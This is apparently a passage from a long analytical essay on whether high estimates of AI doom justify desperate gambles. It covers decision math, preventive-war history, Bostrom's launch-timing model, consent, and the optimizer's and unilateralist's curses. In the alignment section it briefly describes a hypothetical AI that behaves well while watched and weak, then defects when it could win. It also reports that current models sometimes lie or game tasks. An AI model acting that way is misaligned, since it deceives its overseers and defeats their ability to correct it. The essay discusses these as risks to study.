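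The next few years may not settle the matter either. Another study brought worried and sceptical forecasters together to look for questions, answerable by 2030, that would most change their minds. The two groups were about 20 percentage points apart on the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. They expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to narrow the gap by about one point.

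Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, suspects that people worry most about the risks that are hardest to analyse. Someone who first hears of a possible threat to human survival might reasonably put the risk at around 10 percent, and further study would usually lower that estimate. Climate scientists have historical data and tested models, so they can rule out many of the worst possibilities. Researchers studying AI risk have to rely on loose analogies, ambiguous concepts and the behaviour of systems that may differ greatly from future ones. Their estimates may stay high because nobody can examine the risk properly.

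Garfinkel does not conclude that the fears are irrational. A person can expect that clearer thinking would probably reassure them, and still be right to worry until they have done it. Suppose someone puts the risk at 10 percent, and expects that full clarity would lower their estimate to 1 percent nine times out of ten. To be consistent, they must also expect it to raise the estimate to 91 percent the tenth time. They therefore have a strong reason to support research, but only a weak one to do anything drastic before it is done.

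The lack of evidence undermines moderate estimates too. Garfinkel notes that some people start near 50 percent and ask for evidence that AI won't kill everyone, while others start near zero and wait for arguments to raise their estimate. With so little evidence to move them, both may end up close to where they began. In one online discussion, a participant complained that people seem to use 5 percent to mean "can't rule it out", and asked why hardly anyone says 0.1 percent. Another said he had reached about 5 percent by lowering the estimates of better-informed people. If those people noticed this, they would have an incentive to exaggerate.

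### Whether alignment must work the first time

Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and correcting the fault. Yudkowsky expects disaster mainly because the first serious failure of a system able to kill everyone would leave no one to correct it. This argument does not require him to predict exactly how the disaster will happen. Developers can experiment on weaker systems, but Yudkowsky expects some problems to appear only in strong ones. For instance, a system might behave well because it is being observed and is too weak to resist, then stop behaving well when it could win. If so, one would expect to see years of apparently safe AI before a catastrophe.

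This would explain why the most worried people are not reassured by the record so far. But the argument assumes a sharp break between the last system weak enough to study safely and the first strong enough to take over. Kraus finds little support for that assumption. If abilities grow more gradually, each generation of AI could help researchers align the next, and smaller accidents could prompt governments to respond before a fatal one occurs.

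The behaviour of current systems gives some support to each side. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers, points out that users can still trick leading models into producing things their developers tried to prevent, and that the models sometimes lie or find unintended ways to complete a task. It argues that if developers can't solve these problems, they are not on track to solve the harder ones that superintelligence would bring. At the February 2026 summit, some attendees thought developers had already greatly reduced the worrying behaviour of recent models. Others thought the models were still misaligned, in ways that would threaten humanity's survival if the systems were more capable.

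The two sides also disagree about whether AI could help solve alignment. Kraus finds it hard to rule out near-future systems that are capable enough to contribute useful ideas about alignment and still safe enough to use. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system able to find those ideas by itself would be too dangerous to trust, and that people couldn't tell which of its proposals were right.

A reasonable person could raise or lower their estimate of the risk based on this evidence. Moving to 1 percent or 99 percent would be hard to justify, because none of the evidence comes from a system that could defeat the people overseeing it.

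### Gambling without knowing which world we are in

Someone unsure about the baseline risk doesn't know which side of the threshold the world is on, so they don't know whether a wider spread would help or harm them. Let w be their credence, or degree of belief, that the world is one unit below the threshold, and 1 − w their credence that it is one unit above.

The costly gamble in the earlier table had four times the spread of the cautious strategy and an average one unit lower. In the world below the threshold, it raises the chance of success from 2.3 to 15.9 percent, a gain of 13.6 points. In the world above, it lowers the chance from 97.7 to 50 percent, a loss of 47.7 points. The gamble therefore pays only if

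13.6w > 47.7(1 − w)

which means that w must be greater than 47.7/61.3, or about 78 percent.

Someone who is 70 percent sure of being in the bad world has a baseline risk of about 69 percent, which most people would call desperate. The gamble would still cut this person's chance of survival from 31 percent to 26 percent, because most of that chance comes from the possibility that they are wrong about which world they are in, and the gamble would remove much of it.

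The 78 percent figure depends on the numbers in the example. If the gamble had not lowered the average, the break-even credence would have been 50 percent. But whenever the two worlds are equally far from the threshold, any gamble that lowers the average has a break-even credence above 50 percent.

Small doubts about an argument can therefore change the decision. Suppose a person would put w at 95 percent if the case for doom is sound and at 20 percent if it contains a serious mistake, and thinks there is a one in four chance of such a mistake. Their overall credence is then about 76 percent, which is too low to justify the gamble. The same thing can happen with Kraus's three questions, about how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win and how society would respond. If the world is below the threshold only when all three have pessimistic answers, a person who gives each pessimistic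 answer an 80 percent chance, given the others, reaches only 51 percent. They would need about 92 percent on each to justify this gamble.

Finding out which world they are in can help such a person much more than the gamble can. At a credence of 80 percent, the cautious strategy gives a 21.4 percent chance of success and the gamble gives 22.7 percent, a gain of little more than one point. If the person could learn the truth first and gamble only in the bad world, their chance would be about 32 percent, nearly ten points higher than if they gambled without knowing. This is a strong argument for research and testing, provided the answer would arrive while the gamble was still available.

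### The case for preventive war

In the late 1940s some very intelligent people made an argument of this kind about nuclear weapons. The United States had the atomic bomb, and everyone expected the Soviet Union to get it too. The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought that once both sides had the bomb, they would sooner or later fight a war that could destroy civilisation. He argued that the West should press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic weapons, and threaten war if it refused. He expected the Soviet government to give way, but accepted the risk that it would not.

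The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union. He thought war with it was inevitable, and on that assumption it made sense to fight before the enemy had the bomb. *Life* magazine's 1957 obituary quoted him as saying, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?"

President Truman did neither. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and it and the United States went on to build tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. No country has used one in war since 1945. By 1958 Russell was leading a campaign for nuclear disarmament. In 1959 he admitted that he had supported threatening war, but said he did not repent of it because the situation had been different when only one side had the bomb.

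The absence of a nuclear war doesn't prove that forecasts of one were wrong, because a single outcome doesn't show how likely it was. Suppose one person put the chance of nuclear war at 95 percent and another put it at 20 percent. The first gave peace a 5 percent chance and the second gave it 80 percent, so the absence of war favours the second estimate by 16 to 1, which is substantial evidence against near-certainty. If the first person had said 50 percent, the ratio would be only 1.6 to 1. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even, and the absence of war is little evidence that he was wrong.

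The evidence is even weaker for extinction, because anyone alive to look back would find that humanity had survived, however high the risk had been. This matters less in the nuclear case, since a war in the 1950s would probably have left survivors to record it.

The proposed remedy was also far from certain to work. In 1949 a committee of American officers studied the air force's plan for atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that the attacks would kill up to 2.7 million people but would not by themselves make the Soviet Union surrender. If the United States had gone ahead, it would have killed those people to prevent a war that did not happen even without the attack. The people who ordered the attack could never have learned that the war would not have happened, and would probably have kept believing they had saved the world.

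## Whether the default is the worst outcome, and for whom

An attack on the Soviet Union in the late 1940s would have killed a great many people even if it had prevented a later nuclear war. The break-even rule leaves out such harms because it assigns a value of 1 to every future in which humanity survives and 0 to every catastrophe. Premise 2, that the default is about as bad as any outcome could be, holds only if those values are roughly right for the people affected.

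### Maxipok and the value of surviving

The best-known version of this two-valued picture is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's maxipok rule. Under this rule, people who want to benefit the world impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any future without an existential catastrophe. Anyone who follows it needs to know only each option's chance of avoiding catastrophe, and so compares g with s, as under the break-even rule.

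Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, and thought the concept of existential risk was most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, disputes that likely futures divide this way. In its main example, governments can remove a 1 percent risk of extinction from bioterrorism by forming a strong world government, but it would permanently lower the value of civilisation by 5 percent. Following maxipok would mean choosing the world government, although this reduces the expected value of the future from 0.99 to 0.95.

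The paper separates the two effects with a formula. If v is the average value of the futures in which humanity survives by default, and w is the average value of those in which it survives after the gamble, the gamble changes expected value by

(g − s)v + g(w − v)

The first part is the gain from making survival more likely, and the second is the change in the value of survival. For the world government, these are +0.01 and −0.05.

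When the baseline risk is high, the same loss of quality matters much less. A gamble that raises the chance of survival from 5 percent to 15 percent is worth taking as long as the futures it leads to keep more than a third of their value. A gamble that raises the chance from 85 percent to 95 percent also adds ten points, but it is not worth taking if it loses more than about a tenth of that value. People who expect doom can therefore reasonably accept a much worse future in exchange for a better chance of survival. But a plan that triples the chance of survival by handing the world to a small group, and loses nine tenths of the future's value in doing so, is worse than the default.

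MacAskill makes a broader case for caring about the quality of the future in a series of essays, *Better Futures*. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse for the series, argues that humanity could survive and still fall far short of a near-best future. The series starts from the idea that humanity is closer to the ceiling on survival than on flourishing, so there is more room to improve flourishing. Someone who puts the baseline risk at 95 percent would reject that starting point. They could agree with the series about how widely good futures differ in value and still put survival first.

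Defenders of the two-valued picture can reply that any reasonably good civilisation would eventually become a near-ideal one. *Beyond Existential Risk* offers the counterexample of an immortal dictator who rules the world and might learn what is morally valuable but not care, or might avoid learning it for fear of being persuaded. Even without a dictator, groups with different values could divide up space, and the value of the future would then depend on how much space each group controlled.

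Another defence is that goodness has an upper limit. A hundred billion free and happy people on an unspoiled Earth may be so close to the best possible world that further improvements hardly matter. The paper takes this intuition seriously, but points out that few people have the same intuition about badness. Ten times as many people in agony seems about ten times as bad. If goodness has a limit and badness does not, extinction is far from the worst possible outcome.

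### Outcomes worse than extinction

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that futures with severe suffering on an enormous scale are comparable to extinction in both severity and probability. As their title suggests, a well-designed superintelligence could also prevent such futures.

An AI with goals unrelated to human life would probably kill people as a side effect and have no reason to keep them alive in misery. An AI that is almost aligned could pose a greater risk of suffering, because it would care about minds like ours. On his website, Reducing Suffering, the writer Brian Tomasik gives two deliberately simple examples. In one, developers give an AI a perfect description of human values and tell it to maximise them, but an error reverses a sign and the AI minimises them instead. In the other, people ask for a universe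 full of happy creatures, but the AI gets the design of their brains slightly wrong and creates vast numbers of beings with severe mental illness.

Tomasik suggests that this danger rises and then falls as alignment research progresses, because an AI's goals would be nowhere near human values with no research and would match them with perfect research. A desperate plan to launch a half-understood AI before somebody launches a worse one would fall between these extremes, where the danger is greatest, so it could shift some probability from extinction to something worse.

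The probability of outcomes worse than extinction is very uncertain. Tomasik does not think it obvious that almost aligned systems would cause more suffering overall than entirely misaligned ones, which might run simulations full of pain for their own purposes. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, expects that few goals would lead an AI to create fates worse than death, because most simple goals would lead it merely to kill everyone. He therefore thinks designers can stay well away from such fates, for instance by never giving an early system a full description of human values, which would include what people dread most. This is some reassurance about a careful project, but a rushed one might skip the precaution.

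People could also create a future of large-scale suffering, on purpose or through indifference. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* lists human misuse of AI as one cause of such suffering and AI that faithfully follows flawed values as another. An AI system that reflected today's lack of concern for some kinds of minds could make it permanent.

Permanent tyranny is harder to place on the scale. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes a global totalitarian regime that never ends, so maxipok puts it in the same category as extinction. But tyrannies vary in how bad they are. In the online discussion of the FedEx story, one participant worried that a long pause on AI would require a totalitarian surveillance state, and another replied that this would be much better than everyone being killed. That may be right if the regime leaves most private life alone, but it is harder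 to believe if the regime tortures its subjects, especially if AI removed what has ended past tyrannies, such as rulers dying or soldiers refusing to obey.

A simple calculation shows how much these possibilities matter. Let extinction be worth 0 and a good future 1. The default gives a 5 percent chance of survival, and the gamble gives 15 percent but adds a 2 percent chance of an outcome worth −k. The default is then worth 0.05 and the gamble is worth

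0.15 − 0.02k

so the gamble fails once k exceeds 5.

To find their own k, a person can imagine choosing between certain extinction and a lottery that leads to either the good future or the terrible outcome, then ask how likely the good future must be for them to prefer the lottery. If the answer is one half, k is 1 and the gamble is clearly worth taking. If the answer is more than five in six, k is above 5 and they should leave the default in place, even though the gamble triples the chance of survival.

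The result depends as much on the 2 percent as on k. If the added chance of the terrible outcome is 0.1 percent, k has to exceed 100 before the gamble fails. On views that put no limit on badness, k could be so large that a tiny probability of the terrible outcome would decide whether the gamble is worth taking. Many people distrust such calculations, just as they would refuse to pay Thornley's stranger in the alley.

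However, only the risk that the gamble adds to the default counts against it. If the default already includes a 2 percent risk of the same terrible outcome, the two risks cancel and the gamble is better whatever k is. If the default's risk is higher, avoiding the terrible outcome becomes a reason to gamble. Someone who fears that the present race could end in a permanent dictatorship has to count that risk against the default as well as against bold plans.

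### What a failed gamble takes away

A failed gamble can also take away smaller things that the default would have left in place for a while, most obviously years of life. Suppose the default brings a 95 percent chance of extinction in ten years, and a person who escapes it will live another 30 years. Their life expectancy is 10 years plus 5 percent of 30, or 11.5 years. If a gamble today has a 15 percent chance of success and kills everyone at once if it fails, their life expectancy is 15 percent of 40, or 6 years. The gamble triples humanity's chance of survival but nearly halves this person's life expectancy.

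Someone who counts all future generations will think it worth giving up ten years to raise the chance of survival by ten percentage points. But that would take about 80 billion years of life from people who are already alive and have plans.

Acting now also gives up the chance to find out first whether the plan would work. Suppose the gamble's 15 percent chance of success is an average over two cases that seem equally likely. In one, its central idea is sound and it works 30 percent of the time. In the other, the idea is mistaken and it never works. Someone who finds out which is true before acting can gamble if the idea is sound and otherwise keep the default's 5 percent chance, for an overall chance of 17.5 percent. Waiting is then better than acting now as long as the risk of losing the opportunity to gamble in the meantime is below 20 percent.

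Some decisions are worth delaying for the same reason even when nobody is proposing a gamble. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends postponing choices that could become permanent, for example by requiring countries to renew major treaties periodically and by temporarily banning space settlement.

### Gambling for resurrection

Someone who says there is nothing left to lose may be right only about themselves. Economists and political scientists call one version of this problem "gambling for resurrection." A leader who is going to fall anyway takes a risk that could save their position, and the people they lead bear most of the loss if it goes badly.

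The best-known formal treatment in the study of war is a 1994 model by George Downs and David Rocke. According to *Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008), that model depends on leaders knowing more than citizens about how a conflict is likely to turn out, and the way voters respond to this gives some leaders a reason to take risks. Goemans and Fey show that leaders can have reason to gamble even without this advantage. In their model, everyone knows what result to expect, but the public cannot credibly promise to keep a leader who loses. Like the hungry bird at dusk, leaders whose position is at risk therefore face a threshold payoff and gamble when they expect to fall short.

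Suppose the result of a war runs from 0 for total defeat to 1 for total victory, and a leader stays in power only if the result is above 0.5. The country is heading for 0.3. A new offensive has a one in three chance of raising the result to 0.6 and otherwise ends in total defeat. It lowers the country's average result from 0.3 to 0.2, but raises the leader's chance of staying in power from zero to one in three.

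Goemans and Fey apply the model to Germany's decision in January 1917 to begin unrestricted submarine warfare, in which its submarines would attack merchant ships, including those of neutral countries. German leaders believed that they were losing the First World War. They were unwilling to offer political reform, and believed that without it the old political order would collapse unless the peace brought land and money to reward the population. The submarines might starve Britain of shipping and force it to negotiate, but would probably bring the United States into the war. The day before the decision, Field Marshal Hindenburg told his colleagues, "We count upon war with America."

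The chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, had called the submarine plan an all-or-nothing gamble that staked Germany's existence. When he asked where the country would be if the admirals were mistaken, they asked where he expected it to be by autumn without the submarines. Fred Smith had given Roger Frock the same kind of answer, but the admirals were gambling on behalf of some 65 million people. The United States entered the war in April 1917, Germany was defeated the next year, and the emperor lost his throne.

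The admirals' reply assumed that Germany could hardly do worse. But revolution broke out in Russia within weeks of the campaign's start, and by December Russia had stopped fighting. We can't know what peace Germany might have obtained with Russia out of the war and the United States still neutral, but its prospects were better than its leaders thought when they took the gamble.

Motives are hard to establish from a single case, and Goemans and Fey do not present theirs as a rigorous test. The German leaders also had patriotic reasons to fear defeat. But the comparison with Britain supports the explanation. British leaders were prepared to extend the vote, which gave them a way to satisfy the public without winning spoils. They could survive a wider range of results, so they had less reason to gamble with the country.

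### Mortality and the timing of superintelligence

Everyone alive resembles the falling leader in one respect, because without great medical advances they will all die within about a century. But humanity could go on for many thousands of years. People who hope superintelligence would cure ageing may therefore have good personal reasons to accept a risk that would be terrible for the species.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only the interests of people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

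The simplest model assumes that the average person has 40 years left. A successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone with probability x, a launch increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33 percent.

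This model offers only two choices, to launch now or never. Bostrom's next model allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk, at the cost of the people who die in the meantime. If m₀ is the present yearly death rate, m₁ the rate after success, and r the yearly rate at which the risk declines, his solution implies that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

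The starting risk affects how long that takes but not the level itself. With Bostrom's death rates, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 50% | Wait if the risk starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 4 years | 5 years |

When safety research is faster, people require a lower risk at launch, because each year of waiting reduces that risk more. If research is very slow, waiting is nearly pointless unless the starting risk is extreme. So even here, a high estimate of the risk is a reason to wait in most of these cases, and it does not by itself justify a launch.

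In Bostrom's models, caring less about the distant future favours waiting longer, while expecting a better quality of life after success usually favours launching sooner. He also expects safety research to go fastest just after a powerful system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. In many of his models, the best policy therefore includes a pause of months or a few years at that stage, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another model, developers do not know how dangerous the system is and run tests that more dangerous systems fail more often. Their best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, although such tests cannot reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

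The right time to launch also differs greatly from person to person. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the same formula implies that someone with five years to live should favour launching at a risk of 65 percent, while someone with 70 years to live should wait until it reaches 11 percent. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should usually want an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the date forward.

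Most of the objections concern what the model leaves out. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom for setting aside future generations, whose importance Bostrom had stressed in much of his earlier work. For a rough calculation of the effect, suppose that without superintelligence humanity would last another 10,000 years with 8 billion people alive at a time, and that success would lengthen only the lives of people alive today. If everyone's years count equally, the break-even risk drops from 97 percent to about 12 percent. It would be higher if success also improved or lengthened later generations' lives, and lower if humanity would otherwise last longer.

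Häggström also doubts that the model describes what living people want. He suspects that the average person would not accept even a 1 percent risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom does allow for people who value each extra year less than the one before, but with the degree of caution he takes from health economics research, the simple break-even risk falls only to about 93 percent. A person who refuses a 1 percent risk either regards 1,400 years of life as hardly better than 40, or cares about something besides the length of their own life, such as their grandchildren or the survival of everything people have made.

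A critic in an online discussion objected to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The critic argued that, on that reading, the model would justify a launch certain to kill 97 percent of people if it gave the remaining 3 percent 1,400 years each. Someone replied that the figure shows only when life expectancy rises, and that the simple model ignores how gains and losses are distributed.

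The model also depends on a bleak default. Bostrom acknowledges that if other research produced effective treatments for ageing, it could make sense for living people to wait much longer. For example, he says it might be reasonable to launch in 50 years if we were confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In the discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he described concern for existing people as one part of a more plausible moral view.

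An earlier model shows the same gap between personal and collective interests. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. An elderly or ill head of an AI company could correctly judge a launch date to be best for them personally when it is much too early for most people on Earth.

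### Consent to a shared risk

A few companies and governments would decide for everyone whether to develop superintelligence, whereas the risky surgery Bostrom compares it to is the patient's own decision. Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent.

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) gives the example of a taxi driver stuck at a rising drawbridge, who asks the family in the back whether to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing them all, and the family would refuse. The paper argues that the leaders of AI companies, unlike the driver, have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

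Individual consent of the kind doctors require before surgery is impossible on this scale. If every person had a veto, no large project could go ahead. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has argued that anything less than a veto for everyone should not be called informed consent, since some people could not opt out. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, given by a well-informed public in elections where AI risk is a central issue. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable minimum.

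The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2 percent chance that AI development leads to extinction, partly because AI might protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new system separately. If every release carried a 2 percent risk, humanity would be more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases.

Someone who believes the baseline risk is 95 percent can object that nobody consented to the default either, and that holding a referendum while the danger grows is also a choice that harms people. Medicine allows a similar exception when a surgeon operates on an unconscious patient who will die without help. But that exception applies because the patient can't answer, whereas the public can. If a plan would triple the public's chance of survival, its supporters could make a strong case for it to them.

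The surgeon's colleagues would also agree that the patient was dying, but estimates of the danger from AI differ enormously. By the break-even rule, a plan that can backfire may improve the odds if the baseline risk is 95 percent and badly worsen them if it is 5 percent. If someone who believes the higher figure acts alone, someone who believes the lower one is forced to risk their life on an estimate they have good reason to reject.

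## Errors in judging a gamble, and many actors choosing alone

In his "death with dignity" post, Yudkowsky argued against desperate schemes despite expecting almost certain doom. He imagined a reader who has a clever plan for saving the world that almost certainly won't work, but who wants to act as if it will because everyone will die anyway if it doesn't. Most of Yudkowsky's objections concern premise 4, that the actor can judge reliably whether the gamble is better than the default.

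### Yudkowsky's case against desperate schemes

Yudkowsky expects that if humanity survives, it will be because some part of the problem turned out easier than anyone thought, and people who had kept working on the real problem were ready to take advantage. Nobody knows which part that will be, so someone who has bet everything on one part being easy will probably be unprepared if it is a different one.

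Desperate plans also draw people and money away from that preparation. Suppose humanity has a 3 percent chance of surviving because well-prepared people exploit a lucky break, and a long shot would add 0.5 percentage points. If the long shot takes a fifth of the people who would have been preparing, and the 3 percent falls in proportion, it drops by 0.6 points, and humanity's overall chance of survival is 0.1 points lower.

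People who make one improbable assumption because they would otherwise be doomed tend to make more. They might assume that alignment will be easy, then that rival developers will wait, then that governments will stay out of the way. If each assumption has an independent 20 percent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is less than 1 percent. Yudkowsky says that if there were a valid argument for risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could use it only once, and that people who reason this way rarely keep count. A commenter on Ladish's post about playing to one's outs added that such assumptions can slip in unnoticed. For example, a drastic plan to buy time may look sensible only to someone who has forgotten that others might already have a better approach.

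Yudkowsky also thinks people badly overrate untested plans. If a plan in a complicated and unfamiliar field seems to have a 40 percent chance of working, he puts its real chance at zero. Even if he felt sure of a plan himself, he would give it only about a 50 percent chance. Zero is an exaggeration, but a large discount is reasonable when few plans of a given kind work. Suppose one in 200 would work, and a careful reviewer likes 90 percent of the plans that would work and 10 percent of those that wouldn't. A plan the reviewer likes then has only about a 4 percent chance of working.

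The same discount applies to cautious plans, since nobody has tested a treaty on superintelligence either. But Yudkowsky thinks desperate schemes usually do active harm, because the people who devise them answer every objection by saying that we are doomed otherwise. That answer would excuse any flaw, including one that makes things worse. A plan that does enormous damage is also much easier to find than one that solves the problem.

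One reader replied that nothing matters more than preserving humanity, so people should accept even a plan that raises the chance of survival by one in 100,000. The arithmetic is hard to fault, since with 8 billion people alive, such a gain would save about 80,000 lives on average, without counting future generations. Yudkowsky's own measure also gives weight to small gains. He measures "dignity" by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so doubling odds of one in a million counts as much as doubling odds of one in ten.

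Another participant answered that most people can't estimate effects this small and often get the sign wrong. If the default chance of survival is 1 percent, the earlier rule for plans that can backfire implies that a plan with a 1 in 100,000 chance of rescuing a doomed world helps only if its chance of ruining a safe one is below about 1 in 1,000. Hardly anyone could rule out a 1 in 1,000 chance that a desperate scheme would discredit the people working on the problem or provoke a rival at the wrong moment.

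Ladish had a different worry, that constantly telling people their plans will fail discourages them from looking for good ones. He mentioned a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered in this way. That is a reason to keep proposing and criticising plans, which has few downsides, but not to carry one out before the criticism is finished.

### The optimizer's curse

A desperate person usually considers several plans and picks the one that looks best. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose this way should expect disappointment even if each of their estimates is right on average.

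Suppose three plans are all worth zero, and each estimate of a plan's value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. That average rises to 1.03 with four plans, 1.54 with ten and, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, around 2 with 30.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short general proof that the chosen plan's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value. The chosen plan has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as that of the plan that is really best, while its true value is no higher. Its estimate therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best plan's estimate exceeds the best plan's true value, and that second difference averages zero.

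Suppose someone puts the default chance of surviving AI at 5 percent and considers 30 rescue plans, none of which would change it. If the errors in their estimates of the plans' effects have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the best-looking plan will seem to add about ten points, raising the chance of survival to 15 percent. The 5 percent is also an estimate, but it wasn't selected for being the highest of 30.

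The effect shrinks when the plans differ in true value, because the best one is then more likely to be chosen. If three plans are worth −1, 0 and 1, and the errors are as before, a person picks the best one 73 percent of the time. Smith and Winkler originally put the average disappointment in this case at 0.22, but their simulation contained a mistake, and their published correction raised the figure to 0.54 (Smith and Winkler 2007).

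The effect also shrinks when the estimates share an error. Someone who is too optimistic about alignment may overrate many plans by a similar amount and still rank them correctly, though they could be wrong to prefer any of them to the default.

The optimizer's curse is worst for long shots because people know least about them. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated a choice among 30 charitable projects, half of them well studied and half speculative. The true effects of both kinds had an average of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. But the errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives for the well-studied projects and 200 for the speculative ones. The project with the highest estimate was speculative 93 percent of the time. Choosing the well-studied project with the highest estimate instead would have saved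 nearly twice as many lives on average.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one would have expected of such a project before studying it. In the version titotal uses, the estimate gets a weight of

1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²)

and the prior expectation gets the rest. This gives a weight of 0.8 to estimates for the well-studied projects and 0.2 to those for the speculative ones. If the prior expectation is zero, an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200 for a well-studied project and 50 for a speculative one.

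The prior expectation can decide whether a desperate plan is worth trying. Suppose the plan seems to raise the chance of survival by ten percentage points, and this estimate deserves a weight of 0.2, with the other 0.8 going to the prior expectation. If such plans make no difference on average, the corrected gain is two points. But someone who shares Yudkowsky's low opinion of them might think they lower the chance of survival by three points on average, which would make the corrected effect a loss of 0.4 points.

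A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that this correction only replaces one set of fallible estimates with another. Titotal accepts that the correction is hard to apply outside a simulation, because nobody can observe the true effects of most charities, and that a bad correction could make things worse. The true effects of plans to save the world are even harder to observe. But using the raw estimates gives them a weight of 1, which would be right only if they contained no error.

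People may also be wrong about how noisy their estimates are. In a discussion of *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions*, a participant cited a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu on cases where an extreme result suggests that the estimate is unreliable. This can happen when some estimates are much less reliable than others. A plan that seems to raise the chance of survival from 5 to 90 percent may therefore deserve less confidence than one that seems to raise it to 15 percent.

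### The unilateralist's curse

A similar selection happens when many people judge the same plan and any of them can carry it out alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg point out in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) that the most optimistic person then decides for everyone, so harmful plans go ahead too often even if everybody means well and nobody is biased.

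In their model, an act has a true value V, and each actor's estimate equals V plus a random error. An actor goes ahead if the estimate is above zero, which happens when the error is greater than −V. If F(x) is the share of errors below x, one actor holds back with probability F(−V), and N independent actors all hold back with probability F(−V)^N. The chance that at least one of them acts is therefore

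1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor goes ahead 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 58 percent with five actors and 82 percent with ten. By Smith and Winkler's figures, the highest of five errors averages 1.16, so the most optimistic of five actors rates this harmful act at +0.16 on average.

One of the paper's historical examples is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion. At first he told nobody, and other scientists may have made the same choice. When war broke out, he thought Germany would probably build a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set Britain's atomic project in motion. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom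 and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether his disclosure was a mistake. But any one of the physicists who had noticed the danger could have ended the secrecy alone.

With AI, the first person to carry out a desperate plan is likely to have overestimated both the plan's value and the baseline risk. A plan that helps only if catastrophe is nearly certain will appeal mainly to people with the highest risk estimates, and people's estimates differ so much that many must be badly wrong. In the race model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the developers most worried about ruin and about their rivals' weaker safety have the strongest incentive to race.

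The obvious remedy is for the actors to share their evidence and reasons before anyone acts. This can fail if the information is dangerous to share, if the actors don't know who the others are, or if they still disagree afterward.

An actor can also correct for the unilateralist's curse alone, by asking how good the act is likely to be if everyone else has considered it and decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an actor's estimate of an act's value should be before they act on it, assuming acts are worth zero on average and both the true values and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. Each actor should act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54 when there are two actors, or 1 when there are four.

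Otherwise, the actors can agree on who decides. They can defer to existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote or, if they can't communicate, act only if they believe a majority would approve. Even letting the tallest actor decide would remove the bias, since height has nothing to do with optimism. An actor can follow such a rule while still believing that the group is wrong. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. They held to the pause until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the research.

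The table shows how some of these rules perform with five actors, whose errors again have a standard deviation of 1.

| Rule | Chance that a harmful act (−1) goes ahead | Chance that a beneficial act (+1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with an estimate above 0 acts | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| Anyone with an estimate above 1 acts | 11% | 97% |
| The tallest actor decides | 16% | 84% |
| A majority vote decides | 3% | 97% |
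| Anyone can veto | 0.01% | 42% |

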